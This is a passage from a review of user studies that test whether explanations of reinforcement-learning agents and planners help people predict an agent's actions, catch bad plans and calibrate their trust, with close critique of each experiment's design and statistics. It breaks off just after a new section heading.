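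In the rescue scenario, people who received no explanation still predicted the agent's action correctly 62 percent of the time, with three actions to choose from and an "I don't know" option. The paper lists participants' common-sense knowledge as a limitation, particularly in the rescue and fighting scenarios.

### Reward bars and saliency maps

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested both prediction and description, with different results. In the study's simple game, the agent had to attack one of four objects on a map. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its friends were damaged. The 124 participants were university students outside computer science who had never taken an AI course.

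One group saw reward bars, which split the agent's expected future score into six parts, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. Another saw saliency maps of the objects in the game. A third group saw both, and the control group saw only the game and the agent's moves. At each of 14 decisions, participants first predicted which object the agent would attack and then saw its choice with the explanation, so an explanation could help them predict only later decisions. At the end, participants described in their own words how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions against a list of facts about the agent.

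People who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than the control group did (p = 0.005). To separate their effects, the researchers compared everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who hadn't, and did the same for saliency maps. The difference was significant for reward bars (p = 0.012) but not for saliency maps (p = 0.086).

Participants also seem to have learned different things from saliency maps and reward bars. Of the 46 who wrote that the agent was trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen reward bars. The bars display expected scores, so some of these people may just have been repeating what was on the screen. Eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed a flaw that they couldn't simply have read off the screen. The agent expected heavy penalties for hurting its friends even when it was about to attack an enemy, because it had sometimes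 attacked friends at random during training. Saliency maps were more useful for noticing that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die. Ten of the 15 people who mentioned this had seen them.

No group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions, and the group that predicted best changed from one decision to the next. In four of the decisions, at least 75 percent of the control group was right, so explanations had little room to improve accuracy. In others, the agent did something counterintuitive, such as attacking a fort elsewhere when an enemy tank was threatening a friend, and most people in every group predicted wrongly.

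In three decisions, the people with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. A control participant got one of these right by reasoning that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. Participants with both explanations tried to weigh everything they had seen, and one complained that it was "confusing all around". They also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together. The team gives percentages for each decision but no overall test of prediction, because they say the effects in different situations cancel out. That may be true, but someone deciding whether to add reward bars would want to know whether they help overall, and there is no sign in this study that they help people predict.

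### What people read into saliency maps

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, tested saliency maps on an agent that plays Ms. Pac-Man. Their maps shade each object according to whether it raises or lowers the agent's expected score. Forty participants watched ten short clips that stopped just before an important move. After each clip, half saw three screenshots from it and half saw the matching saliency maps, and everyone predicted the move. The saliency group was right 58.0 percent of the time and the screenshot group 56.5 percent. With 20 people in each group, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about six percentage points to a gain of about nine.

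The saliency maps replaced the screenshots and didn't show the maze or what each object was. The saliency group lost that information, so the maps may have helped even though the scores were equal. Laying the maps over the screenshots would have been a fairer test.

The averages also hide large differences between clips. In one, Ms. Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards ordinary pellets. Three quarters of the screenshot group predicted that she would go for the cherry, as a human player might. In the saliency group, 60 percent correctly predicted that she would continue down. The map helped here because the agent and a human player value things differently. In another clip, the screenshot group did better. When the agent plays as a person would, people can predict its move using common sense, and a map can only distract them.

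Saliency maps had a clearer effect in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017). The researchers had planted hints in the Breakout screen, and one agent had learned to rely on them instead of the ball. When people watched this agent play, 67.7 percent said that it mainly used the ball. After they watched the same video with saliency maps, 67.7 percent said that it used the hints. They also became better at judging which of two agents had the more robust strategy. Knowledge of Breakout alone would not have revealed that the agent relied on the hints. But the maps highlight the hints, so the question about what the agent uses mostly tests whether people can read a map. Everyone watched without maps first, so the second viewing may also have helped a little.

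Even experts tend to read too much into these maps. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) collected 46 claims about agents that researchers had based on saliency maps, and found further experimental evidence for only three. A bright patch doesn't show why the agent's output depends on it, so the viewer has to supply the reason.

### When one fact gives the answer

*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) used a prediction task in which common sense was no help. An agent crossed a grid to a green square, and coloured shapes of one kind were dangerous to it. Participants predicted whether it would go up or down around an obstacle. Nothing about a blue square or a purple circle suggests danger, so participants could learn which shapes were dangerous only from the agent's behaviour or from an explanation. The program chose the dangerous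 shapes after each participant's first prediction, so that this prediction was always wrong. The dangerous shapes then stayed the same for two more predictions.

The team trains an extra model alongside the agent for each source of reward. Each model learns how strongly its source affects each part of the grid. The system explains a choice by comparing the agent's path with the alternative. A typical explanation is that the lower path passes near the dangerous blue obstacles and the upper one feels safer. Two other groups received the agent's expected rewards, either as a heat map of the grid or as one average for each path (such as 9.85 for going up and 9.69 for going down). The fourth group saw only which way the agent went.

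| Explanation | Both predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Experiential | 86% |
| Average expected reward | 67% |
| Heat map | 63% |
| None | 55% |

The study had 81 participants, about 20 in each group. The gap between 86 and 55 percent (18 of 21 people against 11 of 20) is statistically significant. The advantages over the heat map and the averages are not, though a study of this size could easily miss a real difference. Participants' comments suggest that the numbers helped less because people who saw them mostly kept reasoning from the agent's earlier moves, much like the group without explanations. Knowing that one path is worth 9.85 and the other 9.69 doesn't help on a new grid unless you also know what made the difference.

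The experiential explanation supplies that, but it also nearly gives away the answer. Once participants have read that blue is dangerous, they need only look at where the blue shapes are to predict the next move. The experiment shows that people can use a relevant fact when they are told it, but find it harder to extract from numbers. It can't show whether they would predict well when several influences compete. The paper applies the method to such a setting, a survival game with 15 sources of reward, but tests it there only by computer.

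### Choosing what to show

A person can also form a mental model by watching the agent, though most of what an agent does is uninformative. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, give the example of a self-driving car that is stuck in traffic for an hour. Their method picks out the moments when the choice of action matters most. It uses the agent's own estimate, written Q(s, a), of the total future reward it will collect if it takes action a in situation s. The importance of a situation is the gap between its best and worst actions:

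I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), taken over all the actions a available in s.

Suppose Ms. Pac-Man's expected score is 300 points if she turns right and 50 if she turns left into a ghost (the numbers are invented). The importance of this moment is the difference, 250. In an empty corridor where the options are worth 300 and 295, it is 5. The method runs 50 simulated games and keeps the five most important moments, each in a short clip with what came before and after. Since the five may all look alike, a second version compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces it only if the new moment is more important.

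Participants watched summaries of Ms. Pac-Man agents of differing skill and chose one to play for them. They were significantly more likely to choose the better agent after seeing important moments than after seeing random clips or the first few minutes of play. Summaries with more varied moments improved their choices further.

This is good evidence that the selection matters, since all the groups saw clips of the same agents. It is less clear what people learned from the clips. Seeing how an agent copes with nearby ghosts shows how skilled it is, and that may be all a participant needs to make the choice. The summary may also leave out the mistakes that a user most needs to know about, because if the agent fails to recognise a danger, its estimates for all the actions there will be similar and the situation will look unimportant.

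Huber and colleagues tested whether saliency maps improve summaries of an agent's behaviour. They showed four groups either important or random moments from Pac-Man games, with or without maps. Participants had to choose the better of two agents and, in a harder task, describe an agent's strategy. People who saw important moments did better at both. Saliency maps made no significant difference in most cases, though there was some evidence that they helped people recognise what information the agent relied on.

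What viewers learn from a clip also depends on how they reason about it. After seeing a car brake for a cyclist, one viewer may infer that it puts safety first and predict that it will brake for a horse too. Another may recall the most similar clip and expect the same action. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) found that people reason differently in different settings, and that a summary can work better when its designers have correctly assumed how viewers will reason. A summary that works well in one game may therefore work less well in another.

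*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) extends summaries to groups of agents that each follow their own policy. In its study, 20 people used both a new kind of summary and an older kind that shows a separate diagram for each agent. They answered more questions with the new summary about how the agents coordinate their tasks. As in the comparison of chat and menu, both versions explained something, so the study compares formats rather than testing whether an explanation helps at all.

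### Working with an agent, and looking inside one

Predicting an agent matters most to someone who has to work with it. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) studied people who worked with an agent without knowing in advance how it made decisions. Explanations helped novices but made experts perform worse, apparently because the attention needed to follow them outweighed their benefit. The people who saw both explanations in the study by Anderson and colleagues had a similar problem, but they had up to eight minutes for most decisions, whereas reading an explanation during live teamwork leaves less time for the task.

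Zou and Borst (2025), in *Algorithmic transparency in path planning*, tested whether people can learn how a planner works by watching it search. At Delft University of Technology, they showed each of 40 non-experts one of two programs that find a short route around obstacles. Theta\* searches a grid and always returns the same route for the same map. Informed RRT\* scatters random points over the map and connects them, so its route can vary between runs. Participants could move obstacles and watch the route change. Over five rounds, the display revealed progressively more of the search, ending with a step-by-step replay.

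In each round, participants answered the same eight questions, such as whether the program always finds the shortest route. The share of correct answers rose from 32 to 54 percent for Theta\* and from 47 to 63 percent for Informed RRT\*. Two of the questions were true-or-false and six had four substantive options, so guessing would give about 31 percent. People who saw only the first level of Theta\* therefore knew almost nothing about how it works, even after about 13 minutes with it.

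It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the display. Everyone went through the levels in the same order, so by the last round they had already attempted the questions four times and spent much more time with the program. Zou and Borst kept the order fixed because each level contains everything in the levels below it, which is reasonable. But they could have kept a second group at the first level for all five rounds to test whether practice alone would raise scores.

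Some of what people learned was wrong. The display drew Theta\*'s search points as squares, which led several participants to change a correct answer about those points to an incorrect one. Participants became more confident each round in their wrong answers as well as their right ones.

### Whether prediction amounts to understanding

Prediction improved most clearly when explanations described in words what an action leads to, what it makes possible or what the agent is avoiding. These explanations help most when the test depends on the fact they mention. Saliency maps have not reliably improved prediction, although they can reveal that an agent relies on something no one would suspect. Reward bars helped people describe an agent, but no study has shown that they help people predict what it will do. Well-chosen clips help people pick the better agent, which is a different skill from predicting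 an agent's actions.

A person can predict an agent well without understanding it. Someone who expects Ms. Pac-Man to behave like a human player will usually be right, but won't foresee when she ignores the cherry. Understanding doesn't guarantee good predictions either. Someone who fully understands Informed RRT\* still can't predict its exact route, because the route depends on random points. The students who discovered that the agent expected penalties for hurting its friends knew something important about it, but this wouldn't have helped them with most of the 14 predictions, since the agent attacked a friend only when it had no other choice.

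Prediction is still a useful test if researchers choose the situations carefully. The most informative situations are those where the agent doesn't do what a sensible person would, because common sense then gives the wrong answer. Some should also combine facts that participants have learned separately, as half of the StarCraft clips did. It also helps to ask participants for their reasons. In the clip with the cherry, all but one of the people in the screenshot group who predicted a left turn mentioned the cherry. Those in the saliency group who predicted that Ms. Pac-Man would continue down pointed to the pellets below. These reasons suggest that many people in the two groups understood the agent differently, although the groups' overall scores were almost the same.

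## Telling good plans from bad ones

A person who has to approve a planner's proposals should be able to accept good plans and reject bad ones, an ability psychologists call discrimination. Someone can know the task or predict the agent's behavior and still lack this ability. For example, a parent may correctly predict that the planner will send the family over the bridge but not notice that today's plan gets them to the match after it has ended. A bad plan can be invalid, or valid but worse than another available plan.

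### Accepting more plans is not judging them better

Suppose a planner proposes 20 plans for family afternoons, 10 good and 10 bad. A trusting user accepts 9 good plans and 8 bad ones, while a careful user accepts 8 good plans and 3 bad ones.

| | Good plans accepted | Bad plans accepted | Acceptance rate | Correct judgements | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting user | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 85% | 55% | 0.44 |
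| Careful user | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 55% | 75% | 1.37 |

If success is measured by acceptance rate, the planner appears most successful with trusting users, who accept nearly every plan. These users also accept more of the good plans, but their approval is very weak evidence that a plan is good.

The percentage of correct judgements is a better measure, but it depends on the proportion of good plans. If 90 of 100 plans were good, someone who accepted every plan without reading it would be right 90 percent of the time. The careful user, who still accepts 80 percent of good plans and 30 percent of bad ones, would be right only 79 percent of the time.

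The measure d′ (pronounced "d prime") avoids this problem. It comes from a theory in which every plan gives the user an overall impression of quality. Impressions vary randomly along a bell curve, good plans make a better impression on average, and the user accepts any plan whose impression passes a certain threshold. The distance between the average impressions of good and bad plans, in standard deviations, is

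d′ = z(share of good plans accepted) − z(share of bad plans accepted)

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.282, z(0.8) is 0.842 and z(0.3) is −0.524. The trusting user's d′ is therefore 1.282 − 0.842 = 0.44, and the careful user's is 0.842 + 0.524 = 1.37. A d′ of 0 means that the user can't tell good plans from bad ones at all.

The formula separates how well people tell good plans from bad ones from how readily they accept any plan. Someone who accepts 67 percent of good plans and 50 percent of bad ones also has a d′ of 0.44. If a persuasive explanation raised those figures to 90 and 80 percent, this person would be no better at telling the two kinds apart. To find out whether explanations improve judgement, researchers therefore have to include bad plans and report how often people accept each kind. They also need plenty of plans,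 because a single answer can change d′ considerably when there are few. If the careful user had accepted one more bad plan, their d′ would have dropped from 1.37 to 1.09.

In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), an AI advises people whether to execute or abort a planned trajectory. In the first phase its advice is always right, so anyone who follows it blindly gets a perfect score, and agreement with the AI can't be distinguished from good performance. In the second phase the advice is right only 60 percent of the time and fails in particular weather conditions. The researchers can then see whether people notice that the AI makes mistakes and whether they work out when those mistakes happen.

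The same reasoning applies to people who check a language model's written reasoning for errors or approve an agent's plan for an everyday errand. None of the main experiments on plans and agents reports d′, but some give enough detail to show whether people were telling good plans from bad ones or just agreeing.

### A search-and-rescue test without impossible plans

The experiments by Chakraborti and colleagues tested model reconciliation, the kind of explanation in which the parent learns about the closed bridge. In their scenario, a robot works inside a damaged building while a human commander outside follows its progress on a map from before the disaster. Rubble has blocked some paths and others have opened up, so the robot's best route can look wasteful or impossible on the commander's map.

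The team first tested whether people would explain plans this way themselves. They had 22 people play the robot and explain 12 plans by marking corrections on a teammate's map. Twelve participants only had to make sure the plan would be valid and optimal on the corrected map, and they mostly marked every difference between the two maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly marked the smallest set of corrections that made the plan valid and optimal.

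Chakraborti and colleagues told some participants to be brief, and concluded from their answers that people prefer minimal explanations when communication is limited. Because of that instruction, the result shows only that people can find a small set of corrections, not that they would choose to. Without the instruction, people preferred the full list, perhaps because the maps differed in only a few places and there was no time pressure. Participants were also more convinced that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some added notes in their own words, such as a comparison between the cost of the route and that of an alternative.

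In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander. On each of 12 maps they saw the robot's proposed route and had to say whether it was optimal or merely good enough to reach the goal. They could ask for an explanation before answering, or pass. Their bonus, up to $10, depended on their points.

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct judgement | +50 |
| Wrong judgement | −20 |
| Request for an explanation | −5 |
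| Pass | 0 |
| Accepting an impossible plan | −400 |

These rules strongly encourage people to ask. Someone who answers unaided with a probability p of being right can expect 50p − 20(1 − p) points, while someone who asks first and then answers correctly gets 45. Asking is therefore better for anyone less than about 93 percent sure, as long as the explanation makes the right answer clear. The 400-point penalty adds to this incentive, because a participant who saw a 12 percent chance that a plan was impossible would do better to pass than to accept it.

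None of the plans was actually impossible. The researchers included the penalty only to stop people from gambling on plans they didn't understand. The experiment therefore can't show whether explanations help people catch a plan that would fail, and accepting such a plan is the mistake a rescue team most needs to avoid.

Most people who asked for an explanation went on to judge the plan correctly, but how much this proves depends on which explanation they received. For those shown either all the differences between the maps or the smallest set of corrections that made the plan optimal, the right answer was always "optimal". These participants could have been right every time by taking any explanation as a sign of a good plan, without looking at the map again.

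The remaining explanations corrected only the facts that mattered for the actions in the plan. They guaranteed that the route was passable, but on four or five of the maps (the paper gives both numbers) they did not guarantee that it was the shortest. On those maps, participants generally gave the expected answer, that the plan was merely workable. This is the study's best evidence that people used the corrections instead of approving whatever the robot had explained.

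Yet the robot's route was optimal on those maps too. It looked too long only because the explanation left out an obstacle on what seemed to be a shorter route. Participants who called the plan suboptimal were mistaken, but their conclusion followed from the information they had, and the team counted their answers as correct. A real commander who reasoned equally well from a partial explanation might reject the best plan available.

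The study also shows which plans people question. On some maps, the robot could propose a route that looked optimal on the commander's outdated map, although better routes existed. These routes had an average cost of 16, compared with 5.5 for the robot's optimal plans, though the two averages come from partly different maps. Participants asked about these routes around a third of the time, much less often than about plans that looked odd. (The exact rates are doubtful, because the paper bases them on 447 cases, but 27 people judging 12 maps can produce only 324.) Chakraborti and colleagues welcome this result because a robot that does what people expect has less to explain. But it is a concern when people have to catch bad plans, because they are less likely to question a poor plan that looks good.

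Everyone in the experiment could ask for explanations, and the reported accuracy covers only those who did, so it is unclear how well people would have judged the same plans without help. The explanations very likely helped, because participants started with false information and the explanations corrected it. But a current map would have corrected it too. The team could have tested whether carefully chosen corrections are worth computing by giving one group the current map with no explanation.

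In the final questionnaire, most participants agreed that the explanations were helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. The robot had shown them 12 workable plans in a row, so their trust might have grown even without the explanations.

### When the explanation includes the answer

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* includes plans that fail and a condition without explanations, both of which the rescue study lacked. Thirty people judged plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms with two grippers. Some plans came from Fast Downward, a classical planner that uses systematic search. The others came from three versions of a planner based on GPT-4o, a language model. One version gave only the plan, one added an explanation, and one let participants have the model rewrite the plan from a step they selected. Each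 person judged two plans from each of the four sources and earned a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting incorrect ones.

| Source | Correct plans | When people accepted or rejected the plan | Correct judgements out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward | 100% | Before learning whether it was correct | 1.76 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | Before learning whether it was correct | 1.52 |
| GPT-4o with explanation | 50% | After reading the explanation | 1.76 |
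| GPT-4o with rewriting | 50% | After seeing the rewritten plan | 1.38 |

Explanations significantly raised accuracy with GPT-4o's plans, from 1.52 to 1.76 (p = 0.020). But participants could read the right answer in the explanation before giving their own. A typical explanation was that the plan was wrong because the robot never moved ball 4 from room 4 to room 1, or, for a correct plan, that it satisfied the goal. Participants judging the plain version learned the answer only after they had decided. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of the reason from the benefit of being told the answer.

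More surprisingly, people with the answer in front of them didn't score 2, because they went against it in about one judgement in eight. They may have been careless, or they may have doubted the explanation because it came with a planner they had already seen fail.

The researchers also wrote the explanations by hand, knowing which plans were wrong. A planning system with this knowledge would have no reason to propose a plan that leaves out ball 4. In normal use, the language model would have to explain a plan without knowing about the mistake, and its explanation might well repeat the mistake. In a fairer test, the explanations would omit the verdict and give only facts, such as that ball 4 is still in room 4 at the end, so that participants have to compare these with the goal themselves. Participants would also judge every plan at the same point.

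The higher score with Fast Downward than with plain GPT-4o (p = 0.071) needs a similar correction. Someone who accepted every plan would score 2 with Fast Downward and 1 with GPT-4o, so a better planner raises the scores of uncritical users even if their judgement doesn't improve. Participants rejected about 12 percent of Fast Downward's plans, all of which were correct. If they also rejected 12 percent of GPT-4o's correct plans, their score of 1.52 with GPT-4o implies that they accepted about 36 percent of its incorrect ones, which gives a d′ of around 1.5. This estimate is rough because the paper doesn't report judgements of correct and incorrect plans separately.

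Participants also rated their trust in each planner from 1 to 7, once after seeing the plan and again after seeing the verdict, explanation or rewritten plan. Trust in Fast Downward rose from 5.68 to 6.27, while trust in plain GPT-4o went from 3.97 to 3.85. Trust in GPT-4o with explanations didn't differ significantly from trust in the plain version at either point. This comparison is fairer than the one for accuracy, because by the second rating people knew in both versions whether the plan was right, and the explanation added only the reason. It seems right that explanations didn't significantly raise trust in a planner that is wrong half the time, although a study of 30 people could have missed a moderate effect.

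Accuracy was lowest with rewriting (1.38), while trust in that version rose from 4.12 to 4.45. Neither figure differs significantly from the plain version's. Even so, the researchers suspect that some people assumed a rewritten plan must be better, although the same model had produced it and half of the plans were still wrong.

### Recognising an agent with a hidden flaw

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which participants had to use explanations to tell a flawed agent from a normal one. The team trained both agents to play Space Invaders, a game in which a ship shoots at approaching aliens and takes cover behind barriers. The flawed agent couldn't see its own ship. After 160 million steps of training, it scored about as well as the normal agent, and people couldn't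 spot the flaw by watching it play. The team had rejected more obvious flaws. An agent that saw only half of the screen stayed in that half, and one that couldn't see bullets spent most of the game hiding.

Each explanation was a screenshot from the game, redrawn with a small change that would make the agent choose a different action. If removing one alien makes the agent stop shooting, for example, that alien was probably a reason to shoot. In the flawed agent's pictures, the ship never moved, because its position did not affect what the agent did. Nothing in the pictures marked this, so participants had to notice it themselves.

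The 60 participants, none of them experts in machine learning, played the game for five minutes and then watched each agent play a full game. They said which agent they thought was faulty and which object it couldn't see. They then went through 20 explanations, ten for each agent, and ticked the objects that the agent seemed to pay attention to. Finally, they saw a chart of their own ticks and answered both questions again.

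Half of the participants saw the redrawn pictures. The others saw real screenshots. Each was the most similar one the system found, among 25 million recorded moments, in which the agent acted differently.

| Explanation | Chose the flawed agent, before | Chose the flawed agent, after | Named the flaw, before | Named the flaw, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawn pictures | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
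| Real screenshots | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 5 of 30 |

Participants knew that exactly one of the agents was faulty, so they couldn't do well by approving or suspecting everything. The results therefore measure the ability to tell good from bad much more directly than those of the two planning studies. Guessing would identify the faulty agent half the time, and both the agent and its flaw 12.5 percent of the time.

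The final gap of 13 people between the two groups is far too large to be due to chance, and it must come mainly from the pictures. On its own, the rise from 17 to 27 could have had other causes, since participants had a second attempt at the questions and had thought about each agent ten times, and one said that the chart had influenced them most. But the group with real screenshots had the same second attempt and the same chart, and did not improve.

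The real screenshots failed because even 25 million moments often didn't include a close match. The nearest one might have many more aliens or come from the start of a new game, so participants couldn't tell which differences mattered. Some showed the flawed agent's ship in a new place, which hid the flaw. In a separate test, people rated the redrawn pictures less realistic than real screenshots (4.00 versus 4.97 out of 6), but the redrawn pictures changed much less at once.

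Olson and colleagues conclude that no explanation is better than a bad one. That goes somewhat beyond their data, since the drop from 19 to 14 could be chance (p = 0.14). The number of people who chose the wrong agent also stayed at nine, while the number who couldn't tell rose from two to seven. The real screenshots seem to have made people less certain more than they misled them. (Elsewhere the paper says that these screenshots significantly improved identification, which contradicts its own counts.)

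Two features of the experiment probably made the task easier than it would be in practice. The researchers adjusted the picture generator for the flawed agent to make the changes clearly visible, which a tester who didn't know which agent was faulty couldn't do. Users also rarely have a sound agent to compare with the one they are testing, which may or may not be flawed. Participants never saw two sound agents, so it is unknown how often the same pictures would lead people to find a fault that isn't there.

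The clue appears with more than one method of generating the pictures. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) compares these pictures with others from a different image generator. In its examples, neither method moved the flawed agent's ship, while both sometimes moved the normal agent's.

### Finding out why an agent failed

Users often know that an agent has failed, for example when it doesn't bring their coffee, but need to find out why. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) tested explanations for this purpose in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*. Their agent made coffee in a simple game world, following odd recipes that could include lava, so participants couldn't rely on what they knew about coffee. The team trained the agent in a kitchen that never changed, then moved, blocked or removed an object and recorded what the agent did.

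The explanations use a world model, a program that learns to predict what the world will look like after an action. The team trained a second model to do the reverse: given a situation and the action that led to it, it reconstructs the situation before. In an invented example, the agent walks past the stove when the user wanted it to start cooking. The forward model predicts the result of cooking, and the backward model reconstructs a scene in which the agent would have chosen to cook. If the stove is further to the left in this scene than in the real kitchen, someone has probably moved it.

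All 70 participants watched a video of each failure and saw four snapshots from it. For 37 participants, each snapshot came with a picture of the scene the agent had expected. Everyone then chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random answer had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| What the team had done | With expected scenes | Without |
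|---|---|---|
| Removed an unnecessary object | 27 | 3 |
| Moved a necessary object | 86 | 33 |
| Blocked a necessary object | 62 | 27 |
| Removed a necessary object | 84 | 42 |
| All four | 65 | 27 |

The difference is significant in every scenario, with p-values below 0.006. Singh and colleagues also report a test that treats all 280 answers as independent, but the results for each scenario are convincing without it. People who had the expected scenes took about as long as the others (3.55 minutes per scenario against 3.68) and found the work less demanding.

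It is less certain that they learned how the agent makes decisions. The agent was trained in only one version of the kitchen, so its expected scene closely resembled the kitchen before anyone changed it. Participants could find the cause largely by comparing that scene with the snapshot, while the control group had only the snapshot. An ordinary photograph of the original kitchen might have helped as much, without any model of the agent, and a third group with such a photograph would have tested this. In a real building, however, people may not know what the agent's training environment looked like, and the generated scenes could then show them what they had no photograph of.

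The experiment also doesn't measure whether people can tell success from failure, because the agent failed in every video and participants knew it. Even so, the group with explanations gave significantly higher trust ratings (p = 0.034). If they were rating the agent, the explanations increased their trust in something they had just seen fail four times. Their higher trust would be more justified if they were rating the error reports, as some of the questionnaire's wording about "the tool" suggests.

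### The same explanation, with a procedure for using it

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, asked whether people need help to use even a good explanation. They adapted the after-action review, a debriefing method that the US Army developed for training exercises. Participants answer a fixed series of questions about each decision, such as what happened, why it happened and what should change. In earlier exploratory studies by Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, participants reported that the method helped them organise their thoughts.

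The 65 participants had experience with strategy games but had never taken an AI course. They watched an agent play a version of StarCraft II in which two sides send troops towards each other's bases. At two points in the game, they saw a diagram of the agent's reasoning, showing the moves it had considered, what it expected the opponent to do, the situations it predicted and its chances of winning. The diagram contained ten errors. In one, the agent predicted that its opponent would have two units of a certain type by the next round, although the opponent had only one building that could make them, and it could make only one per round. The errors arose naturally as the agent learned, but the researchers exaggerated those that were too subtle for people to notice.

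Both groups saw the same diagram. The control group could explore it freely and report problems in any order. The review group answered the review questions, could give each problem a label of their own, and had to finish one row of the diagram before starting the next.

| | With review | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten errors found | 23% | 8% |
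| Share of reports that identified an error | 18% | 12% |

People with the review found more errors, and a larger share of their reports were accurate, although the increase in accuracy was only just significant (p = 0.046). The review therefore seems to have improved judgement to some extent. If it had only made people less hesitant to report things, a larger share of their reports would have been mistaken. Khanna and colleagues write that people with the review were about six times as likely to find each error, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference. The share of errors found was about three times as high.

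The review group also spent significantly more time on the task, so the questions may have helped partly by making people work longer. It is unclear which parts of the review mattered. Participants whose labels referred to the game, arithmetic or the agent's predictions tended to find more errors, but this doesn't show that the labels helped, because people who understand what they are looking at would also choose better labels.

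The low scores in both groups matter as much as the gap between them. The control group found fewer than one error in ten, despite having a full diagram of the agent's reasoning and up to 40 minutes for each of the two decisions. Even with the review, more than four reports in five identified none of the ten errors. Some of those reports may have been reasonable, since the researchers had told participants that anything they considered a problem was a problem. But participants knew in advance that this agent would lose and that their job was to find faults. A user who expects a system to work would probably look less carefully.

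### Checking the rules a robot must follow

Some researchers hope that showing people the rules every plan must obey will spare them from inspecting individual plans. They write these rules as formal specifications, which are precise logical statements about what must happen and when, and often describe them as easy to interpret. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers that made such claims about one family of the logics used in these specifications. None of the papers had tested the claims on people other than their own authors.

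In the study, 62 people checked rules for a blue robot team in a game of capture the flag. The robots had to reach the flag and bring it home without running into a red player. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. If not, they had to say whether no plan could obey the rules or some plans that obeyed them would lose.

This is harder than checking one plan. In an invented example, suppose the rules require a robot to be at the flag at some point, to be at home at some point and never to touch a red player. The obvious plan, to fetch the flag and return home, obeys these rules and wins. A plan in which the robot starts at home, walks to the flag and stays there also obeys them but doesn't win. The rules are therefore invalid, and a person can discover this only by finding a plan that obeys them but doesn't win.

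Participants answered 45 percent of the cases correctly. Guessing at random among the three answers would have scored 33 percent, and calling every specification valid would have scored about 50 percent, because half of them were valid.

Participants tended to trust the rules even when they shouldn't have. They were right more often than wrong when the rules were valid, but wrong more often than right when the rules allowed a losing plan, and both differences were large. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped checking once they had thought of one winning plan. The team also reanalysed an earlier study of students and researchers trained in a related logic. This group did better overall, on an easier task, but also had more difficulty with cases that broke the rules than with cases that satisfied them.

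Neither translating the symbols into English nor presenting the rules as a decision tree significantly changed accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the English version. The 13 participants with experience in formal methods did slightly better, but they were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. The others were only slightly more confident when they were right. An organisation therefore couldn't catch the mistakes by rechecking only the cases its reviewers felt unsure about.

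In a follow-up, *STL* (2024), Hurley, Paleja and colleagues tried active learning, a teaching method in which people work through the material themselves, but the task remained difficult. Siu and colleagues suggest instead showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid. People then couldn't approve every specification, because they would have to pick one, as participants in the Space Invaders study had to choose between two agents.

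## Trust and whether it matches reliability

People who can tell good plans from bad ones still have to decide how many to check, and that decision depends partly on how much they trust the planner. Skipping checks saves time when the planner has never failed but is reckless when it fails often. *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) quotes Lee and See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable.

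Reliance is behaviour, and it can be higher or lower than trust. A parent who trusts the planner may still check each route because their child would be very upset to miss the match. Another parent may distrust the planner but accept its plan because there is no time to make a better one.

Trust or reliance is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is. People over-rely when they accept plans they should reject, and under-rely when they reject plans they should accept. The match has to hold for individual plans as well as overall. If half of a planner's plans work and a user accepts half of them, the overall rates match, but the user may have accepted the plans that don't work.

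### When a rise in trust does harm

Suppose a planner gives a parent 100 plans for family afternoons, 50 of which would work. Accepting a plan that works saves the parent 20 minutes, accepting one that fails loses 40, and rejecting a plan neither saves nor loses time. The table compares the parent's results without explanations, with explanations that make every plan sound better, and with explanations that help reveal the bad ones. All the numbers are invented.

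| Explanations | Working plans accepted | Failing plans accepted | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 200 |
| Persuasive | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 | −300 |
| Informative | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 700 |

Both kinds of explanation lead the parent to accept more plans, and both would probably raise a trust rating, so a researcher who measured only trust would consider both successful. But with the persuasive explanations, the parent loses five hours instead of saving more than three.

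Persuasion can also help. If 90 of the 100 plans worked and the parent accepted the same shares of good and bad ones as before, persuasive explanations would raise the time saved from 1,000 minutes to 1,380. Whether more trust is good therefore depends on how reliable the planner is. If a study doesn't report that reliability, readers can't tell whether participants trusted the planner too much or too little.

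### Why a rating can't be compared with a success rate

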